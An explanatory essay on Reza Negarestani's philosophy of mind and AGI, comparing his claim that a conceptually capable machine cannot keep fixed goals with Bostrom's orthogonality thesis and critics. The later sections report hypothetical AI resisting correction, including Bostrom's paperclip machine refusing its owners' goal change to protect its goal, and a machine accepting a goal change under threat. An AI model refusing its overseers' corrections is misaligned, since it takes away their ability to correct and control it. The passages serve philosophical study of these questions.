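# Reza Negarestani on Intelligence That Revises Its Own Ends, and Plato's Idea of the Good

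## Negarestani's book and the idea of mind behind it

Reza Negarestani (born 1977) is an Iranian philosopher who writes about mind, reason and artificial intelligence. His book *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) uses an imagined machine to work out what anything must be able to do to have a mind. The last chapter uses the result to describe philosophy as the activity by which thought makes itself more intelligent, guided by what Plato called the Good. Negarestani draws on Kant, Hegel and two American philosophers who reworked their ideas, Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom.

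Negarestani grew up in Shiraz during the Iran-Iraq war. In an interview with Fabio Gironi, *Engineering the World, Crafting the Mind*, he recalls hiding philosophy books between his science books during his last two years of school. He then did badly in the entrance exam that was supposed to lead to medicine, and chose systems engineering because it looked closer to philosophy. His first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), mixes horror fiction, Middle Eastern politics and Islamic theology with philosophy. He wrote it under the influence of Nick Land, a British philosopher who expects capitalism to produce a machine intelligence beyond human comprehension. Negarestani has since broken with Land, and he thinks *Cyclonopedia* fell short of its ambitions. By the time of *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* (2014), he was a rationalist who held that being human is a commitment one takes on as a reasoner,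 and that its obligations grow as one follows them through. He directs the critical philosophy programme at The New Centre for Research & Practice.

### The book and its automaton

Negarestani begins *Intelligence and Spirit* by asking what it would mean, philosophically, to speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with at least all the mental capacities of a human being. The first of the book's eight chapters sets out a theory of mind, and the second is about whether human beings are the right model for an AGI. Four of the next five build a model agent step by step, with a chapter on time in between. The eighth, "Philosophy of Intelligence", contains the closing argument. In an appendix, he argues that induction, the drawing of conclusions from past regularities, could not be enough for general intelligence.

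Negarestani gives a two-part answer to the second chapter's question. In a talk that covers the same ground, *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, he holds that an AGI should match human beings in function but may differ from them in structure. It needs the abilities that make it possible to judge, give reasons and revise oneself, but not a human nervous system, human senses, or a language with human tenses. He thinks that two opposed camps miss this. Sceptics believe that only a creature built like us could think, and enthusiasts believe that enough prediction and problem-solving will add up to a mind. In his view, both begin from a narrow picture of the human being, which the sceptics inflate and the enthusiasts shrink.

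Negarestani builds what he calls a toy model to separate what a mind needs from what human minds merely happen to have. The model is simple enough for a reader to see its hidden assumptions and change them. It is an automaton named Kanzi. Moynihan (2019) explains in *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist* that the name honours a real bonobo who learned an artificial language, signed for "stick" and "marshmallow" near a fire, and made himself a dessert.

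Kanzi begins with little more than sensors, a memory, and built-in goals such as self-preservation. The review article *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le, 2019) describes Kanzi's first scene, which Negarestani borrows from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A fuzzy grey item (a monkey) comes out from behind another fuzzy item (a bush), approaches a black pattern (the monolith) and makes a noise. Kanzi can tell that one item lies behind another and that one impression came before the next. It can anticipate and react, but it has no concept of a monkey or of itself.

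### What a mind does, and why it takes more than one

Functionalism is the view that something is a mind because of what it does, whatever it is made of. In the book's words, mind "is only what it does". On this view, a mind could be made of silicon, but Negarestani adds that a functionalist has to say which functions matter and what it takes to carry them out. If every process that handles information counted as thinking, rocks would think too, and the word would no longer explain anything.

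He starts from an achievement and works down to its conditions, taking the first steps from Kant. To judge that the thing on the table is a toy robot, the mind must first place its scattered impressions in space and time. It must also carry earlier impressions forward in memory and combine them with later ones into a stable image. Finally, it must bring the image under a concept, which works as a rule for what belongs together. Negarestani illustrates this with a Lego set, where the bricks are the images and the concept of a robot is the rule by which these bricks, put together in this way, make one robot. Kanzi, watching the monkey, has something like the first two capacities but lacks the third.

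The missing capacity depends on norms. A norm is a standard of how one ought to think or act, and it still holds when somebody breaks it. A speaker who calls a green thing red has made a mistake, and the rule for "red" stays the same, whereas physicists would have to rethink gravity if a stone failed to fall. On Moynihan's reading, Kant discovered that every description of the world relies on norms, which do not themselves describe anything. Sellars applied the point to perception, distinguishing having a sensation from being justified in trusting it. Brandom placed the norms in inference. To grasp "red" is to know that whoever calls a thing red must also accept that it is coloured, and may not call it green.

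On this view, thought is still part of nature. Negarestani thinks that science can and should study the physical conditions of thinking, but he calls it a category mistake to expect such a study to explain what thoughts are as moves under rules. Moynihan stresses that the distinction is between two uses of language, not two kinds of stuff. That makes the distinction easy to accept, but it also limits what anyone can conclude from it. How a particular machine will behave does not follow from the claim that "ought" does not reduce to "is", so any conclusion about what a future AI would do needs a further step.

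In the fifth chapter, Negarestani describes how Kanzi could come to follow a norm. He gives it a device for making sounds and puts it with two automata, Sue and Matata, who already think and speak. When the grey item moves behind the black pattern, one of them makes a certain sound. Kanzi learns to match the sound to the event, and then to its own awareness of the event, so that its awarenesses now carry labels. Soon its companions' reports conflict with what it senses, or concern things in which its built-in goals gave it no interest. Negarestani argues that Kanzi needs a community because it would otherwise have nothing to compare its impressions with. Living among others lets it discover that the world only seemed a certain way to it, and so form the idea of a world that is a certain way regardless of how it appears to Kanzi.

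In the sixth chapter, the sounds become symbols. An animal's alarm call correlates with predators, but it does not tell other animals which predator has come or where it is. If a continuous call breaks up into separate sounds that stand for nothing by themselves, a speaker can combine them, using one for the type of predator and another for its position. Kanzi can then report that the grey item was there and is now next to the monolith. The seventh chapter adds the giving of reasons. Kanzi asserts that something is red, and Sue replies that it is red mixed with blue. If Kanzi accepts the reply, it has to call the thing purple and drop whatever followed only from its being red. The forum essay *Reza Negarestani’s Intelligence & Spirit* notes that Negarestani uses ludics, Jean-Yves Girard's theory of proofs as moves in a dialogue, for the logic of such exchanges.

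Kanzi has joined Geist, Hegel's word for mind or spirit. Negarestani takes it to mean a mind that exists only among several agents who share a language and hold one another to account, not a larger person above them. A noise counts as a claim because others can challenge it, and Kanzi counts as a thinker because others treat it as answerable for what it says. Hegel called language the *Dasein* of Geist, the form in which it exists, and the sixth chapter takes its subtitle from that phrase.

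Sue and Matata already have everything that Kanzi lacks, so the story explains how a newcomer enters a community of reasoners but not how the first one arose. The sixth chapter describes automata whose noises settle, with use, into a small stock of distinct sounds. That would account for the sounds, though not obviously for standards of using them correctly. The thought experiment may also show one way a mind can develop without ruling out others. Le, defending Land, offers bitcoin as a counterexample, since its shared ledger distinguishes genuine transactions from duplicates automatically, without a reflective, language-using mind to mediate. The example has some force against the claim that sorting the true from the false always takes a conversation, but less against Negarestani's main point, because the ledger only applies a test, while people judge and argue about whether the test is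 a good one.

### From behaviour to intelligence

At the book's New York launch in November 2018, Negarestani and his editor, Mackay, discussed the difference between mind and intelligence, which the book's closing argument depends on. Negarestani distinguished three levels. The lowest consists of intelligent behaviours, such as recognising patterns, directing attention to a task and solving problems. These are common in nature, and algorithms can reproduce many of them. The second is mind, the set of faculties that gives the world a structure and so makes it intelligible. The third is intelligence, which determines what to think and what to do with the capacities that mind provides. The early Kanzi, reacting to grey shapes, is on the first level. It has reached the second once it can say that the monkey only seemed to be behind the bush. It reaches the third when it asks what its ability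 to speak and judge is good for, and whether it should go on as it has.

Negarestani denies that accumulating behaviours ever produces a mind, because a collection of learning algorithms contains no criteria for appraising and revising what it has learned. When Mackay asked whether "mindedness" was then a magical extra ingredient, Negarestani said no. He replied that judgements form a connected web, and that no single specialised algorithm can do the work of the whole web, but several kinds of computation at several levels could. His claim is about how the parts fit together, so it doesn't rule out thinking machines. In the conversation, neither he nor Mackay gives a test for when the parts fit together well enough.

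An agent on the third level has a self-conception, a view of what it is, that gives it grounds for changing itself. Once changed, it has grounds for a new self-conception. For example, while the automaton Kanzi has no view of itself, it simply pursues its built-in goals. Once it sees itself as a speaker whose reports others rely on, it has a reason to check them, and checking them makes it a different automaton that would describe itself differently. Species also change, but not because of any view of what they are. Negarestani therefore says that a mind has a history and not merely a nature. Nothing in the loop as described makes the next version better than the last, and he grants that it can go badly wrong, because an agent's view of itself may be far from accurate.

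This is also why he prefers Hegel to Kant. Kant treated space and time as fixed forms of human experience, while Hegel allowed thought to question even its own categories. The fourth chapter takes an example from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used counting to explain why entropy, roughly the disorder of a system, increases. Far more arrangements of molecules are disordered than ordered, so a system will most likely drift towards disorder. But the counting argument works the same in both directions of time, so it gives just as much reason to expect high entropy in the past. It doesn't explain why entropy was ever so low. Boltzmann's original derivation hid this problem by assuming that molecules are uncorrelated before they collide but not afterwards, which already contains the difference between past and future that he meant to derive. In the more modest version of his argument, Negarestani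 concludes that we cannot infer the nature of time from our experience of it. An intelligence that learns this has found that part of its picture of the world may come from its own make-up, and it can try to build theories without that part.

The loop works on the intelligible, which is whatever an intelligence can understand, explain or justify, including practices and values as well as facts. Negarestani (2022), in *The Inhuman*, holds that there is no concept of intelligence without the intelligible, and nothing intelligible without reasons. Moynihan calls this link the core axiom of the earlier book. The axiom is partly meant to rule out Land's idea of an intelligence that grows by sheer force and owes nobody an explanation. For Negarestani, no number of facts about the world can settle by themselves what is worth doing, so an intelligence must also answer for its actions and values.

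The axiom has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, we cannot call a thing intelligent unless we can make some sense of what it does. Few would object to this, and a chess program meets the condition. On the strong reading, the thing must also be able to ask for and give reasons for its aims as well as its beliefs. The closing argument requires the strong reading, and the main support for that reading is Kanzi's upbringing.

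Negarestani argues, roughly, that an intelligence decides what to do with its mind by giving reasons. It can also ask for reasons for its own ends, so it can revise them, and he infers that no machine with the full range of human conceptual abilities would be stuck with a fixed goal. Philosophy is the long effort to ask what thought is and what it could make of itself, so he describes it as a program for building intelligence that began long before computers. But revision can make an agent worse as easily as better unless the agent has something to aim at, so he turns to Plato's Good, which he reads as the ideal by which an intelligence judges and improves itself and its ends.

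## Philosophy as a program for making intelligence

Three years before the book appeared, Negarestani described philosophy as a program in *What Is Philosophy?*, an essay that the art journal e-flux published in two parts, in November 2015 and January 2016. He reused much of it in the book's last chapter, as the quotations in Moynihan's review show. Page 451 repeats, in nearly the same words, the essay's point that thinking is possible because of certain material causes and social activities, not in spite of them. A line on page 466 differs from the essay by one preposition, a line on page 469 is identical, and the matches follow the essay's order. But Moynihan also quotes passages with no close counterpart in the essay, on page 456 about desanctifying intelligence and on later pages about risk and death. The essay is therefore a good guide to the chapter from about page 450 to 470, and a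 poorer one to the rest.

### Axioms that act on one another

Negarestani's programs start from a choice of axioms, as school geometry does. In geometry the axioms stay fixed as theorems are added, but he treats a program's axioms as modules that act on one another. One module can change how another behaves, and whoever experiments with the program can repair an axiom, combine it with others or drop it. The axioms alone do not determine the program's effects, so to understand it, one has to ask what it brings about when it runs. He calls the things it could bring about its realizabilities.

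Negarestani gives an example that he admits is "imprecise and rudimentary". Socrates is a rational life-form and does something, x, as a rational life-form, so a rational life-form can do at least x. Negarestani then adds circumstances and a second person. In one situation, Socrates does x. In another, Confucius does y, which is also typical of a rational life-form. These are the two axioms, and the program consists of the ways x and y can respond to each other. Each man's situation becomes part of the other's environment, and the exchange can produce activities that are not in either axiom.

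Negarestani leaves x and y blank. Suppose we fill them with Socrates' method of asking people to justify what they claim to know and Confucius' method of training pupils in ritual until good conduct becomes a habit. Combining the two could mean that pupils question what each ritual is for, or that they practise asking for reasons every day. The order also matters, because a school that questions first will teach only the rituals that survive questioning, while a school that trains first will have pupils who know from experience what they are questioning. The teachers could also forbid questions in the first year or bring in a third thinker. Negarestani counts such changes as experiments with the program, since they add or relax constraints on how the axioms combine.

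The example makes it plausible that a program can yield more than its axioms state, but it depends on first choosing Socrates' questioning, rather than his eating or sleeping, as typical of a rational life-form. That choice already requires some idea of what rational life is, which the program should help to discover. Negarestani can reply that this first idea is provisional, because every axiom is open to repair. But repairing an axiom requires some standard for telling a better one from a worse one, and his definition of a program doesn't include such a standard.

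### From "can" to "ought"

Philosophy's first axiom is that thought is possible. Negarestani thinks a great deal follows from this seemingly trivial claim once people act on it by asking what else thought could do and what it could become. They can then work on their thinking, which no longer merely happens to them. He says the claim "thought is programmable" then becomes the task "thought ought to be programmed". Likewise, he turns the claim that thought cannot be contained into the demand that it ought not to be contained.

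Negarestani reasons that if thought has ends of its own, it has to protect them from outside control, whether by an authority or by the accidents of how thinking first arose. At first this means resisting interference. But a thinker's present make-up also limits which ends it can form and pursue, so independence comes to require changing that make-up, including its biology and culture.

As it stands, the step from "can" to "ought" fails. People can learn to forge signatures, but that gives them no reason to do it. The second pair is weaker still. If nothing could contain thought, forbidding anyone to contain it would be pointless, and if something could, the first half of the pair would be false. Negarestani calls it a wager, so he may mean it as a bet that thinkers make rather than as a premise.

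Negarestani makes a better, conditional argument elsewhere. In *The Inhuman*, he argues that if self-determination and self-revision distinguish human beings, then we ought to commit ourselves to them to remain intelligible to ourselves. In the second part of the e-flux essay, he likewise treats self-transformation as compulsory only for a thought that intends to stay intelligible. Mackay puts it more bluntly in *Reengineering Philosophy*, the published version of his launch conversation with Negarestani, where he says that those who refuse the task admit they have no real interest in thinking.

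A conditional "ought" binds only people who accept its condition, and some people might not. Negarestani's account of norms suggests the reply that anyone who gives reasons for refusing is already exchanging reasons, and so has to withdraw claims that turn out to be wrong. That is a fair reply, but it supports only a duty to correct one's thoughts, not a duty to rebuild the thinker. A mathematician who finds a gap in a proof, for example, can usually close it with the brain she has.

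The two duties are closer when a thinker's make-up causes the mistake. If the human experience of time misleads physicists, as Negarestani suspects in his discussion of Boltzmann, then correcting the mistake might require new instruments or notations, and perhaps one day a different kind of mind. This would justify changing the conditions of thought wherever we have found a particular limit and the benefits of the change outweigh the drawbacks. Negarestani accepts something like the second condition. He asks that action take account of its circumstances and resources, without starving other activities or damaging the social and natural structures that support them. His argument can therefore support a duty to revise oneself when there is good reason to, though other considerations can outweigh that duty. But he often writes as if it supported a general command to remake thought in every possible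 form.

### Thought as an artifact

Negarestani uses "the artificial" to mean a product of craft whose purposes are not already present in its materials, though the materials' properties allow them. Artificialization means finding or making such purposes by giving a thing a new use, moving one of its functions to a new setting, or rebuilding the thing itself. He thinks reasoning about artifacts therefore follows a looser logic than textbook deduction.

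Textbook deduction is monotonic, which means that if A entails C, then A together with any further premise d also entails C. If all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, he is mortal whatever else we learn about him. But a cook might conclude from the premise that this is a jam jar (A) that it is the thing to use for keeping food from going mouldy (C), and then learn that the lid has been replaced with gauze (d). The jar now lets air in and water drain out, which makes it good for sprouting beans. C no longer follows, and the end that the jar serves has changed from preventing growth to encouraging it. The glass was always watertight and transparent, which allowed this use, although the jar was not made for it.

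In textbook deduction, using a premise twice gives the same result as using it once. Negarestani says that this principle, idempotency, also weakens when people reason about artifacts, since different uses of the same thing can have different results. For example, a canning lid may seal well the first time and leak the second.

If the jar cracks, the conclusion fails just as it did with the gauze, but the cook still wants to keep the jam and looks for another jar. Similarly, when a road closes, delivery software changes the route but keeps the destination. Non-monotonic reasoning is therefore compatible with a fixed goal, and a machine can be good at it without ever revising its goal. Negarestani needs the case of the gauze, where the end itself changes, but there the new end came from a person who wanted other things besides jam.

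When the artifact is thought itself, the maker and the material are the same. Negarestani finds early examples among the Cynics, the Stoics and the Confucians, who treated life as a craft of thinking. They structured their emotions to fit the ends of thought rather than discarding them. He argues that this showed thinking to be an activity that people can train and redirect, "special but not supernatural". In *The Labor of the Inhuman*, Negarestani had already called the revision of commitments non-monotonic, because following one through can reveal that it conflicts with another or leads nowhere. If a thinker's ends are among the premises, a new premise can overturn them too. This explains how a mind could revise its ends, but gives no reason to think that every capable mind would.

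### Why build an artificial general intelligence

To remake thinking, we have to know what it consists of. Philosophers and linguists mostly study its rules, while empirical scientists mostly study the brains and societies in which those rules operate. Negarestani thinks the two inquiries meet in computer science, especially in work that treats computation as an ongoing interaction between a system and its environment. The more precisely these inquiries describe thinking, the more sense it makes to ask whether something other than a human could think.

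Negarestani distinguishes three ways of trying to make intelligence. A simulation copies some of a system's outward behaviour by other means. An emulation reproduces its inner workings, so that the same behaviour results. A reenactment reconstructs the conditions under which the system develops through contact with its environment. Kanzi's upbringing among other speakers comes closest to the third.

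In the second part of the e-flux essay, Negarestani calls the artificial realization of general intelligence a necessary step in thought's self-determination. To build a mind from other materials, people have to separate what thinking needs from what is merely human, as the Kanzi model does in theory. They use what they know about how thought works to make another thinker, so that thought is no longer bound to the form in which it began. Negarestani describes AGI as a "culminating state" of the program, and later as only the initial state of a new kind of intelligence. These descriptions are consistent if AGI ends the period in which thought learns to remake itself and begins the period in which it does so.

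Negarestani is less clear about whether the new thinker has to be a machine. He says that artificial realizations of thought can include social systems, and that thought may explore its possibilities in a self, a social formation or a machine. If a reformed society is enough, thought could determine itself without anyone building an AGI. To show that an AGI is necessary, he needs a reason why a society would not be enough. His argument about separating the human from the general shows at most that a machine would be an especially informative test.

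Negarestani opposes two ways of thinking about AGI that leave out this purpose. One is faith in a coming technological singularity, a point after which machines would rapidly outgrow human control and understanding. He thinks its believers extrapolate from the current technological climate, relying on myths about technology or on achievements largely unrelated to one another. The other is reverence for natural intelligence. Its adherents find intelligence in self-organising matter and treat what evolution produced as the standard for what thought may become. He accuses both groups of confusing causes with reasons. Trends in computing may produce powerful machines, and evolution produced human brains, but neither fact establishes what kind of intelligence is worth making.

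The distinction is sound, but it is a weaker objection to forecasters than Negarestani suggests. A prediction of rapid progress in AI is a claim about causes, and someone can be right about it without having any view on whether the progress is good. His case against Land has a similar weakness. In his conversation with Mackay, Negarestani argues that if capitalism is producing intelligence of its own accord, it shouldn't matter to Land what any human agent does. But a process can be hard to stop and still depend on what people do, as prices depend on the decisions of buyers and sellers. His better point is that the existence of such a process doesn't give Land a reason why anyone should support it.

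### Chukhrov's objection

The philosopher Keti Chukhrov attacked this approach in *The philosophical disability of reason* (*Radical Philosophy*, 2020). She accuses Negarestani and the media theorist Luciana Parisi of confining philosophical thought mainly to computation. In her notes, she cites another of Negarestani's essays, "Revolution Backwards" (2015), rather than the one in e-flux, but the objection applies to both. She draws on the Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov, who resisted attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to turn cybernetics, the science of control and self-regulating systems, into a new philosophy.

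Ilyenkov made the point with a satirical story, *The Mystery of the Black Box* (1968). An inventor builds machines that improve themselves. One of them, a thinking ear, learns to hear everything on Earth. It has no need to improve further, because there is nothing to hear in space, but its algorithm keeps driving it to improve. The machines set up a Black Box to swallow contradictions like this one, and eventually they cut off the inventor's head and replace it with a memory device. The story is a weaker objection to Negarestani than it seems, because the ear cannot ask what hearing is for and so, by his definition, has intelligent behaviour but no intelligence.

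Chukhrov's main argument is that thinking develops through bodies, shared activity and other people, including earlier generations, rather than in a brain or a network alone. She recalls Alexander Suvorov, a deaf-blind student of psychology, who told an audience that he saw and heard through the eyes of his friends and of all humankind. She concludes that reproducing thought digitally would require building a whole machine civilisation, independent of the human one. One could not load a person's reason into a computer either, because it never has a stable form that could serve as input.

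Negarestani agrees with much of this. In an earlier piece, also called *What is philosophy?* (2014), he describes the mind as a system of collective practices and links the liberation of intelligence to new ways of living together. Kanzi becomes a thinker only in company, but its companions can teach it, so it does not need a separate civilisation. The programs in the e-flux essay include Stoic exercises as well as software, and they can take in new input and new axioms while they run. He believes minds are computable, but that doesn't reduce philosophy to running an algorithm.

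Contradiction is harder for Negarestani to account for. According to Chukhrov, an algorithm has to solve or neutralise a contradiction, while a thinker can learn something new from it. Her example is Ilyenkov's reading of Marx, in which Marx explained value by going outside the theory of value to barter, which the theory treated as an exception. A program in Negarestani's sense could add barter as a new axiom and revise the rest, but he doesn't explain what would lead it to consider barter. Chukhrov doesn't show that no machine could make that move, and logicians have built formal systems in which a contradiction doesn't make every statement provable.

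Chukhrov and Negarestani disagree most sharply about mortality. Chukhrov holds that human beings reason because they are weak, mortal and dependent on one another, and that thinking has a point only as long as thinkers remember this. Moynihan quotes Negarestani's opposite view from the last chapter, that thought does not serve the life that death takes away, so thinkers need not be humble before death. At the launch, Negarestani added that natural processes may condition a mind without steering it. He can fairly say that the origin of reasoning does not determine its purpose. But if Chukhrov is right that need and vulnerability give thinkers their reasons to think, a program that treats every condition of thought as replaceable could remove those reasons along with the limits.

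## Why a general intelligence would not keep a fixed goal

Negarestani's account of programs explains how a mind could revise its ends, but he also makes the stronger claim that a mind of the right kind could not have a fixed goal at all. This claim builds on a distinction he draws in the second part of the e-flux essay between exhaustible and inexhaustible ends. Avoiding rotten food is an exhaustible end, because somebody who smells the fish and throws it away has nothing left to do. Staying healthy is an inexhaustible end, because no meal, walk or vaccination completes it. His other example of an inexhaustible end is freedom, which he contrasts with a social struggle at a particular point in history.

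He calls the thought of an inexhaustible end "time-general", meaning it is not tied to one moment or circumstance. The thought that this fish has to go is only about today's fish, while the thought of staying healthy applies just as well tomorrow, to a different meal or to a choice between two jobs.

Negarestani says that an intelligence reasons from its inexhaustible ends, not towards them. For example, someone who wants to stay healthy and knows that some fish would make her ill concludes that she should avoid it. Health is a premise in this reasoning, and she can use it again with other facts. If she reasoned towards health, she would treat it as something to achieve and could stop once she had achieved it. The premise also connects actions that otherwise have little in common, such as throwing out fish and going to bed early, and Negarestani thinks this gives an agent's practical life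 its unity.

However, an end can be inexhaustible without being open to revision. The standard example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses it in *The Superintelligent Will* to show how strange a machine's goals could be. No number of paperclips completes this goal, and the machine has something to do in every situation. Bostrom adds that even the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could keep a machine busy forever, since it could always check its work once more. Health, unlike the paperclip goal, is open to revision, because people can disagree about what it consists in. A dancer and a doctor may argue over whether a strict diet is healthy, and the outcome changes what they pursue. Negarestani needs ends that are open in this way, and he describes the practical truths that guide the intelligence he has in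 mind as "ever-present though revisable".

### The argument from concepts

On page 397 of *Intelligence and Spirit*, Negarestani writes that an artificial agent with at least the full range of human conceptual abilities "can have neither indelible norms nor fixed goals", even if its makers originally wired it to maximize paperclips (quoted in Moynihan). He also writes on that page that the ideals of such machines will "necessarily be susceptible to the self-correcting propensities of reason" (quoted in Le). Both sentences are about machines that use concepts and reason about what to do, so a chess program with a fixed goal is not a counterexample.

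The book's account of concepts suggests the following argument for the claim:

1. To use a concept is to answer to norms. A machine that calls something a paperclip has to accept what follows from that, and it can be wrong.
2. Anyone who answers to a norm can ask whether it is a good one.
3. A machine with the full human range of concepts has a concept of its own goals. It can state them and work out what they imply.
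4. It can therefore ask whether it ought to have those goals, and consider reasons against them.
5. So none of its goals is fixed.

Step 5, the last, is the weakest. If "fixed" means "beyond question", step 5 only repeats step 4. If it means that the goal stays in place whatever the machine concludes about it, step 5 doesn't follow. A smoker can describe her craving for cigarettes, list the harm it does her and judge that she would be better off without it, and still have the craving. Reasoning would remove the paperclip goal only if the machine's judgment of the goal controlled what the machine does, and the first four steps don't guarantee that.

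Moynihan defends the claim by separating how often something happens from whether it is right. A norm holds however often people break it, so he distinguishes what is possible in the sense that it could happen from what is possible in the sense that it is consistent with a rule. We can learn only about the first kind of possibility by counting cases. He thinks people fear paperclip maximizers because they confuse the two. They picture intelligence as a power to produce more and more of something, and leave out the ability to ask whether it is the right thing to produce. He concludes that the worry about "quantitative giants, yet axiological dwarfs", machines with huge capabilities but stunted values, is probably overdone.

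Moynihan is right that the existence of paperclips, however many, doesn't show that there ought to be any, and a machine that understood the word "ought" would know this. But it could hold its beliefs to a standard without revising its goal. It would correct a miscount or give up a false theory of metals, because such errors would lead it to make fewer paperclips. It would have no such reason to correct the goal. Moynihan needs a further argument that whoever has standards for beliefs must also have them for final goals, and his distinction, which applies to rules of every kind, doesn't provide one.

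### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom defends the opposite view. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

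The orthogonality thesis is about what could exist, not what people are likely to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that some arguments about AI move from this possibility to a stronger claim, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. But the possibility alone is enough to contradict Negarestani, who says that no agent with human concepts could have a fixed goal.

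Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental reasoning, which is skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. He distinguishes this from rationality with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom also says that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might lack the faculty for understanding them and still plan superbly.

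He adds a reason why such a machine would protect its goal, which he calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it will usually count a change of goal as a loss. In an example with invented numbers, a paperclip machine expects to make 1,000,000 paperclips over the next ten years if it keeps its goal. Its owners propose to give it the goal of protecting wetlands instead. It would then make only 40,000 paperclips, all before the changeover, so it refuses. The owners point out that the wetlands shelter 300 rare species. The machine believes them but still refuses, because the species do not add to the number of paperclips.

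In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) describes a case in which the machine would agree to change its goal. A more powerful machine threatens to smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the first machine makes protecting ecosystems its goal instead. The first machine accepts because the change will result in far more paperclips. Bostrom lists milder cases, in which an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or drop part of a goal that takes up too much storage. In all these cases, the agent judges the change by the goals it already has.

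The same difficulty affects step 5. The machine can ask whether making paperclips is a good goal, but it needs some measure of "good" to answer, and in Bostrom's picture its only measure is paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine could not see that preserving ecosystems is worthier. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until something worthier turned up. He admits that this is a little circular, because it assumes that a machine can have such a stable final goal, which is the point in dispute. Negarestani could also deny that the machine has only one measure. An agent that learns to speak the way Kanzi does learns to accept corrections on matters that its built-in goals give it no reason to care about. But those corrections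 concern what it says about the world, and Negarestani has to show that it would also come to accept corrections to its goals.

### Whether the dispute is about a word

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at planning, while Negarestani uses it to mean the activity of deciding what to think and do. Both could be right, since planning skill might serve any goal while an agent that gives reasons could question any goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a similar ambiguity in the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. The premise that a superintelligent machine would escape our control relies on the idea of a general intelligence like ours, only greater, while the premise that it could have any goal relies on the idea of instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon doubt that any single notion of intelligence makes both premises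 true.

They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps asking what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They also imagine a Go program that plans to rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and ask why a program that can think of that could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. The question is a good one, but the general is a poor example of an agent changing its goal, because she changes her plans while still aiming to win the war. A paperclip machine could also change its plans while still aiming to make paperclips.

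Häggström replies that the program could consider the thought without accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. Häggström suggests that people change their goals so readily because they don't know what they want. He says an objective "better" could change the program's goal only if there were moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and anyone who discovered them would act on them. He is sceptical but does not rule this out. Negarestani, who finds standards in the exchange of reasons, may not need moral truths of that sort. But he needs something like the third condition, since an agent that accepts a reason but doesn't act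 on it keeps its old goal.

The dispute is partly about the word "intelligence", but also about which machines are possible. Bostrom would say that a machine could talk and argue as well as any philosopher, understand every objection to making paperclips, and go on making them. Negarestani has to say either that nobody could build such a machine or that it would not really have human concepts. If he chooses the second answer and has no independent test for having those concepts, his claim becomes true by definition, and the machine would be just as dangerous. Bostrom himself warns that a system can fall short of normative standards and still be very powerful.

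According to Le, Negarestani replies to the point about power by arguing that stories about superintelligence give the machine abilities such as persuading, threatening and plotting, all of which presuppose some self-knowledge. If so, a mere planner may be less capable than the stories suggest. But a swindler can understand what counts as a reason for the victim without being moved by it, so skill with other people's reasons doesn't require openness to them.

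### Revising a goal, and revising it for the better

The argument from concepts supports at most the claim that an intelligence can revise its final goal, not that it will, or that it will do so for the better. Le takes Negarestani to imply that we need not fear a malevolent AGI, because it would be able to update its goals in dialogue with others. That conclusion requires the revisions to be improvements, which openness to argument doesn't guarantee. Argument might persuade a kind machine to give up its kindness, just as it might persuade another machine to stop making paperclips.

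Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, comes close to claiming that a general intelligence will change its goal, using two arguments that do not depend on Negarestani's theory of mind. One is that a machine has to interpret its goal using what it understands about the world. A machine told to maximize paperclips has to decide whether an object still counts as a paperclip when there is no paper left and nobody to use it. More exact instructions do not remove the problem, because even the definition of the metre depends on physical theory for its concepts of light, vacuum and the second. If someone ordered us to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, we would have to decide what the order could mean. A machine that keeps learning about the world may therefore end up doing something quite different under the same instruction.

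Totschnig's other argument, from validity, is that a general intelligence would know that a goal gets its authority from some value it serves, and so would adopt only goals it considered valid. He concludes that we need not fear a paperclip machine but cannot count on an obedient one. The argument from meaning is stronger, since it shows that a fixed wording does not ensure fixed behaviour. The argument from validity assumes that a machine will pursue a goal only if it finds the goal valid. Bostrom can reply that a machine might pursue its goal as a hungry animal looks for food, without asking what authority the goal has, even if it were able to ask.

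Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues for improvement from premises he thinks Bostrom accepts. Since nobody can write out a complicated goal in code, the machine has to learn it. But learning requires a standard of correctness, and if that standard is another goal, the standard was the real final goal all along. Petersen proposes coherence as a standard that is not itself a goal. The machine would adjust its goals and beliefs until they fitted together, much as someone who wants to be happy gradually works out what that involves.

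Petersen then extends the requirement of coherence to other people's goals. A machine that plans ahead has to treat its later selves as partners in its plans. If it is software that can copy itself, its later selves are not sharply distinct from its descendants. Petersen thinks the machine would also see itself as a descendant of its designers, and see their goals as continuous with those of other people. Making all these goals cohere would be close to ethical reasoning. He puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%, and grants that the argument may fail if someone could specify a simple goal in advance, such as making paperclips of an exact alloy, shape and size.

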